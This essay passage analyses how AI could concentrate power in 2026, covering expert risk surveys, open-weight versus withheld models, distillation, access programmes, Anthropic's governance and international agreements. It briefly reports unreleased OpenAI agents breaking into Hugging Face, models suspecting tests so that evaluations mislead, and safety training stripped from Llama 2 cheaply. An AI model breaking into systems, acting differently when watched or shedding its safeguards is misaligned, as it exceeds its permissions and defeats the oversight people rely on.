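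In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies began arguing publicly about delegating society's decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. On 25 November Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, which reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman, like Wang, supported keeping humans in charge.

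Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

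Amodei's distinction is sensible for any one task. Kulveit and his colleagues would presumably answer that governing consists largely of tasks, such as drafting budgets and deciding who qualifies for a benefit, and that a country could hand over thousands of them without voting to be governed by a machine. The employees' reported view is also a new form of guardianship, with a machine as the guardian, so Dahl's objection that technical knowledge doesn't settle questions of value applies to it too.

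The quarrel was about whether humans should stay in charge, with little discussion of which humans, even though a dictator with a robot army would also be a human in charge. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's work or asked the government to intervene, and remarked that stopping would take power away from the industry's leaders. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thought superintelligence wasn't coming at all and that the danger lay in the people who controlled the software.

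### How 272 experts ranked the danger

Specialists now rank concentration of power near the top of the dangers of AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Experts judged the severity of only those risks they knew something about.

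The experts rated the severity of "power centralization" over the following five years at an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. This placed it fourth, but only just behind the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. They gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual (95 per cent confidence interval, 12 to 25 per cent), and an 11 per cent chance with practical, affordable precautions. Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most, and 23.5 per cent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

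The 18 per cent covers more than an AI-enabled coup, because the category included the concentration of wealth as well as power, and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy, and $100 billion is not a large sum for the AI industry. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated forecasts. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, since all 24 risks went through the same questionnaire.

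One participant explained that precautions seemed to have limited effect because the companies that develop AI are usually also best placed to profit from it, and can use the profits to strengthen their position. Technical measures alone won't reverse that advantage.

### Slow adoption and wide distribution

Several of these accounts assume that armies, governments and firms will adopt powerful AI soon after somebody invents it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process by which organisations learn to use those products. Power stations were supplying electricity to cities in the 1880s, but American factories gained little from it until the 1920s. Owners first had to replace the single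 steam-driven shaft with separate motors, rearrange the buildings around them and train people to work differently. Where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

This is a serious objection to the idea of an army of loyal robots. If replacing most soldiers takes thirty years, there will be several elections and many inquiries in that time, and more time to discover a hidden loyalty. Governments could also anticipate the intelligence curse if change is that slow.

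The objection is weaker where nobody else has to adopt anything. AI companies are the first to use their own models, which within a few years have come to write most of their code. A group that used AI to break into other people's computers wouldn't have to wait for its victims to change how they work. Davidson and colleagues also expect war, or the fear of it, to make armies less willing than usual to wait before adopting AI.

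Other critics think these scenarios include too few actors. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* objects that they describe a struggle between one or two laboratories and their governments, although capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already everywhere. A study from RAND, the American research institute, goes further, arguing that millions of models and agents, copied cheaply and working together, already amount to a superintelligence spread across the world and largely beyond anyone's control. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*.

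The RAND study is evidence against the idea that only a few people will have access to AI, but it also describes the spread of AI as dangerous in its own right. A few people could still have exclusive access to better models even if good ones are widely available. How much protection open models give depends on how far behind they are and how fast the leaders are advancing. The calculation with dx/dt = x² shows that the gap in capability can grow even if the delay stays constant.

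### Owning the machines

Running a free AI model still requires computers that cost money. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that people may need capital to profit from an open model. For example, a student and a bank can download the same model, but only the bank can afford the computers to run a hundred thousand copies of it.

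The paper mainly argues that because anyone can copy any kind of information for almost nothing, its price in a competitive market falls towards zero, and the people who produce it struggle to earn a living from it. AI makes it much easier to extract what is valuable from other people's articles, research and data. The largest firms can do this on a huge scale while keeping their own discoveries private. The paper sees no natural end to this consolidation, because each merger makes the combined firm more powerful than its parts were separately. It calls the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which wealth, information and market power end up with very few owners or even one. Unlike Vinge's singularity, this one need not be hard to understand.

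If this is right, the people who gain control may be owners of physical assets rather than researchers. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a study from a European think tank, includes chip suppliers and data centres among the places where power may gather. Drago and Laine likewise expect landlords and energy companies to prosper when most businesses that serve ordinary people are failing. But the companies that own the data centres still need experts to make them useful, and in 2026 they were competing fiercely for them, so capital and understanding are hard to separate for now. If AI could do the experts' work, as Sutskever and Brockman had feared in 2017, experts would lose much of their bargaining power and power stations would be more valuable than ever.

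Aschenbrenner seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In September 2024, three months after writing about the few hundred people who could see the future, he founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, to profit from the growth of AI. He understood the machines better than most people and used that knowledge to buy shares in the companies that would own them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, rates them as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

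## Whether to restrict or spread the knowledge, 2015 to 2026

Giving everyone access to the best AI is one way to prevent a small group from gaining power by being the only one to have it. But a model that finds security flaws for a hospital can find them just as easily for a blackmailer. Keeping the model secret denies it to the blackmailer, but leaves the knowledge, and whatever power comes with it, to a few companies. OpenAI's founders promised openness in December 2015 and within a month were privately discussing becoming less open.

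### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered how openness would affect what he called the control problem and the political problem. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such AI to use it for the common good. He thought publishing methods and code would probably make the control problem harder but also make it less likely that a small group would keep the benefits for itself.

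Competition is closer when every laboratory can use the same methods, so none gets far ahead, but none can stop without falling behind. Bostrom imagined an AI that was finished except for six months of work on its controls. A team with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but a team with only a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the work.

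Publishing the methods might also spread power less widely than people hope, because computing power would then matter more, and those who already have money and political power can get it most easily. In some circumstances openness could even help a tiny group take everything. Suppose an AI requires three discoveries, and a small laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of making each one while a large laboratory has a 40 per cent chance. If each must make all three alone, the large laboratory is eight times as likely to succeed (6.4 per cent against 0.8 per cent). If two of the discoveries are already public, it is only twice as likely.

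A laboratory could start open and close later, as OpenAI did. Bostrom thought this might capture the early benefits and avoid the later dangers, but he pointed out that a policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share if the laboratory can reverse it.

He was more confident about other kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed plainly good to him, and a laboratory could let outsiders examine its goals and plans without giving them its code. He suspected that outsiders would help most with safety, because developers soon notice if a model doesn't work but can fool themselves for longer about whether it is safe.

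### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model, GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

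By then OpenAI was no longer the only one with such a model. In August two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published their own version of the full model with about $50,000 of computing. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The delay did give researchers some time to study how well people recognised machine-written text, and the public lost very little by waiting.

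A company that withholds a frontier model now can expect to keep it to itself for longer than OpenAI could with GPT-2. OpenAI had published enough for others to reproduce GPT-2, and they could afford to. Few people could do the same with a frontier model.

### One model under two names

The danger was also much easier to demonstrate by 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write programs to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A small group of organisations got the model first so that they could repair their systems. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards,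 to everyone.

Anthropic released the current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but a filter redirects requests that look like high-risk hacking or most kinds of biology research to a different Claude model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos. OpenAI similarly gave only trusted testers the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model at first.

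Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out tiers of access for security work. A researcher who proves her identity and describes her work can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defence, and should hear back within two days. The next tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 people in each. The highest covers up to 25 people in an organisation that has permission to attack systems such as power grids or those banks use to send one another money. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for that tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

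Access matters a great deal to the people who get it. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's results in finding flaws. But approved users learn only what the model can do, not how Anthropic made it. Anthropic also learns about them, since it normally keeps records of their Mythos use for 30 days, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

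According to Marciniak, a company's rules start to resemble government when people need its service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the company makes its decisions, and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. Anthropic's programme avoids some of these conditions, because the company publishes its criteria and has competitors. A rejected applicant can also reapply after seven days, although the same company will judge the new application.

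A government can cut off everyone's access to a model. In mid-June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended both models for all users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

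The officials behind the ban presumably knew far less about the models than the people who had trained them, but this did not weaken the order. They also did not have to follow clear published rules. Investors and executives told Axios that month that they wanted rules for access to frontier AI instead of case-by-case decisions.

### Models that never leave the company

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI would restrict access much further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the safety problem,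 while others wanted training to stop. One compromise, also described in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to sell products for business, science or mathematics that use a model's abilities without giving customers the whole model.

Mills did not name her sources, and the companies employ thousands of people, so her article can't show how common these opinions are. But a partial version of the arrangement already exists. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model and routinely trains exploratory models for its own use.

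OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models at its own expense. Anthropic had already delayed the main training of one recent model to improve security.

Keeping a model inside the company would reduce misuse by outsiders, who couldn't reach it to trick or misdirect it. It would not protect the public from the company or from the model's own behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible.

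Keeping the best models inside the company would also leave outsiders knowing less. A journalist or legislator can now pay for a subscription and see roughly what frontier AI can do. Without that access, they would have to rely on the company's account or on an assessment like METR's, from which Anthropic removed much of the evidence. Employees would learn from the new models and use them to build the next ones, while the public would be debating older models that the people in charge no longer used.

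The arrangement would also produce the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues treat as one route to an AI-enabled coup. The Tennessee Holler, an American news site, asked why companies should keep their power and funding if they consider their models too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The question is fair, and restricting release doesn't resolve it. Ending the training of stronger models would stop the lead from growing in this way only if competitors stopped too.

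### Giving the weights away

Other companies publish their models' weights, the trained parameters. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model, and its maker can't read their questions or turn it off. A business built on a downloaded model would have kept working through the two weeks in June when Fable was unavailable. Researchers can also examine the activity inside an open-weight model, which customers of a closed one can't do.

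Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a dispute in Washington over open-weight models. Researchers, start-ups and other supporters consider broad access essential for competition and scientific progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers that powerful open-weight models are dangerous. The two companies would benefit if the government hindered rivals that give their models away, so it is reasonable to discount their warnings a little.

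Releasing a model for download is still dangerous, because a company can improve the safeguards on a model it runs itself but can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33. Presumably a model that is good enough at programming can work out much of what was left out.

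In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest among open-weight models at that time on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

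These comparisons are with models that the public can use. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after that, everybody else gets their own copy eight months after the company did. If the company never releases its model, nobody outside can measure the lag.

Downloading a model's weights also teaches people less than they might expect about how it was made. The file contains the finished parameters, but it usually comes without the training text, the training code, or any record of failed experiments. Somebody with the file can adapt the model to a new purpose and study how it behaves, but would still struggle to train a similar one from scratch. People who download a model are in nearly the opposite position to the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who knew the principles of a weapon but didn't have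 one.

A few developers publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle releases the training data and code for its OLMo models, along with copies of the models saved partway through training. Outsiders can therefore trace much of what the models do back to how the institute made them. But these models are much less capable than the frontier ones, and the leading companies have shown no sign of following the institute's example.

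### Learning from another model's answers

Abilities can spread even when a company doesn't publish its model's weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to answer similarly. This gives the weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities without the developer having to repeat all the work that went into the stronger one. The developer learns how the stronger model behaves, but not how its makers trained it.

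Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one of several reasons.

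Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing how the Chinese companies trained their models. If the official is right, China's best models would fall further behind once American companies blocked distillation. If the other two are right, the Chinese companies also have a good deal of their own know-how, and blocking distillation would only slow them down.

American companies have a moral difficulty here too. Vincent and colleagues point out that AI laboratories train their models on text scraped from other people, some of it pirated, and that other laboratories then try to train on those models' outputs. A novelist whose books were used to train Claude might have little sympathy for Anthropic when somebody copies Claude's answers.

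Defences against distillation can leave ordinary users knowing less. In September 2024 OpenAI decided to show users only a summary of the reasoning its o1 model wrote before answering, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Keeping a model entirely internal would be the most effective defence, since outsiders can't train on answers they never see. Companies therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold their best models.

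### Spreading oversight instead

Several proposals would let more people check on AI companies without giving those people the technology. The most direct is outside evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, but Anthropic could choose whom to invite. A law could require such access. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was developing safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

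Evaluators increase the number of people who understand what a company has built, but they gain no control over it unless they or a regulator can block a release. The most serious objection is that tests may mislead even an evaluator with complete access to a model. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

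Employees often know things that evaluators don't think to ask about. OpenAI used to have departing employees sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused in 2024, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the policy after journalists exposed it. Since January 2026, California has protected employees who work on serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and has required larger companies to let employees report concerns internally and anonymously. After Mills's article appeared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees.

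Whistleblowers can inform the public or a regulator, but somebody else has to act on what they report. They will also become less useful as AI takes over the research, since fewer employees will know what their company is doing.

Governments could also pay for computers that universities would use to study large models. The US National Science Foundation has run a small pilot of this kind since 2024. Marciniak argues that researchers need enough computing power to test companies' claims and look for risks without depending on the companies they are evaluating. He doesn't think they are entitled to unlimited amounts. Cloud companies already give universities free computing, but he notes that this may steer research towards topics that suit the companies' platforms.

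Public computing would help researchers understand AI better by giving them access to machines. Its main weakness is cost, because a fixed budget would soon fall behind the rising price of the largest training runs. Academics would also lack the weights of closed models such as Claude, so they could study similar models but not check claims about Claude.

Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and others who produce information to bargain with AI companies as a group. The group could ask for payment, regular reports and limits on how companies use models trained on its members' work. This would give many people some control, much as transport workers had in Veblen's account of industry. The plan depends on companies continuing to need new material from people, and companies already hold an enormous amount of old text. The group might also break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues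 ask governments to clarify or change the rules.

Another approach is to train the model to refuse some requests. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document the company uses in training that describes how the model should behave. It tells Claude not to help anyone take power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, it limits what anyone with access to the model, including its owner, can do with it. It could preserve something like the check that the KGB unit provided in Moscow in 1991.

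But Anthropic writes the constitution and can change it. The document also covers only the company's general-access models, and a conspirator with enough authority could have staff train another model without it. Such a promise protects the public much better from a customer than from the company's leaders. It would be more reassuring if outsiders could confirm which model the leaders were using and how the company had trained it.

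### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Companies can also limit their leaders through their own rules. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus is the best recent example because the company had to disclose who would hold the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of share, with only one for sale.

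Those shares, called Class A, carry one vote each, but together they have only 49.9 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company belonging to the seven co-founders has the other 50.1 per cent through a single Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can presumably decide these matters even if every other shareholder votes against them.

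A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the directors, while the founders' votes largely decide who fills the remaining seats. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security, and they may not directly own Anthropic shares. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace them with directors who would.

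The people at the top of this structure are harder to remove. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would elect their own successors. Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose their special vote only once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. They can give away most of their shares without losing it. Investors can sell their shares, which may hurt the company but doesn't change who runs it. Customers and the public have no vote.

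The structure could help if investors wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model for profit, because they could not force it to. It divides control among a few people and gives the trust real power over the board, but it gives nobody else access to the models or a better understanding of them. The strongest objection is that it protects the mission from outsiders but lets insiders decide what the mission requires. Anthropic's prospectus called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That description comes close to what Dahl called guardianship. Anthropic did warn investors that the trust's and the founders' interests might differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

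A legal power to dismiss someone may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. No similar revolt has tested the power of Anthropic's trust.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

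National laws and company rules have little effect on a developer in another country. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. If they do, they will understand one another's problems somewhat better, and a government might hear about a dangerous fault before it causes an incident in its own country.

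The Paris Call does not change who has control. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and companies can presumably decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. An alert system without the two leading countries would miss a great deal.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 23 November). The appeal changes nothing by itself, but a binding agreement could move some decisions from companies to governments and give countries without frontier models a say in them.

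An agreement would be difficult to reach because the United States and China would have to accept limits on a technology in which each is trying to beat the other. Either can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce it. Guterres could only appeal to them, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.
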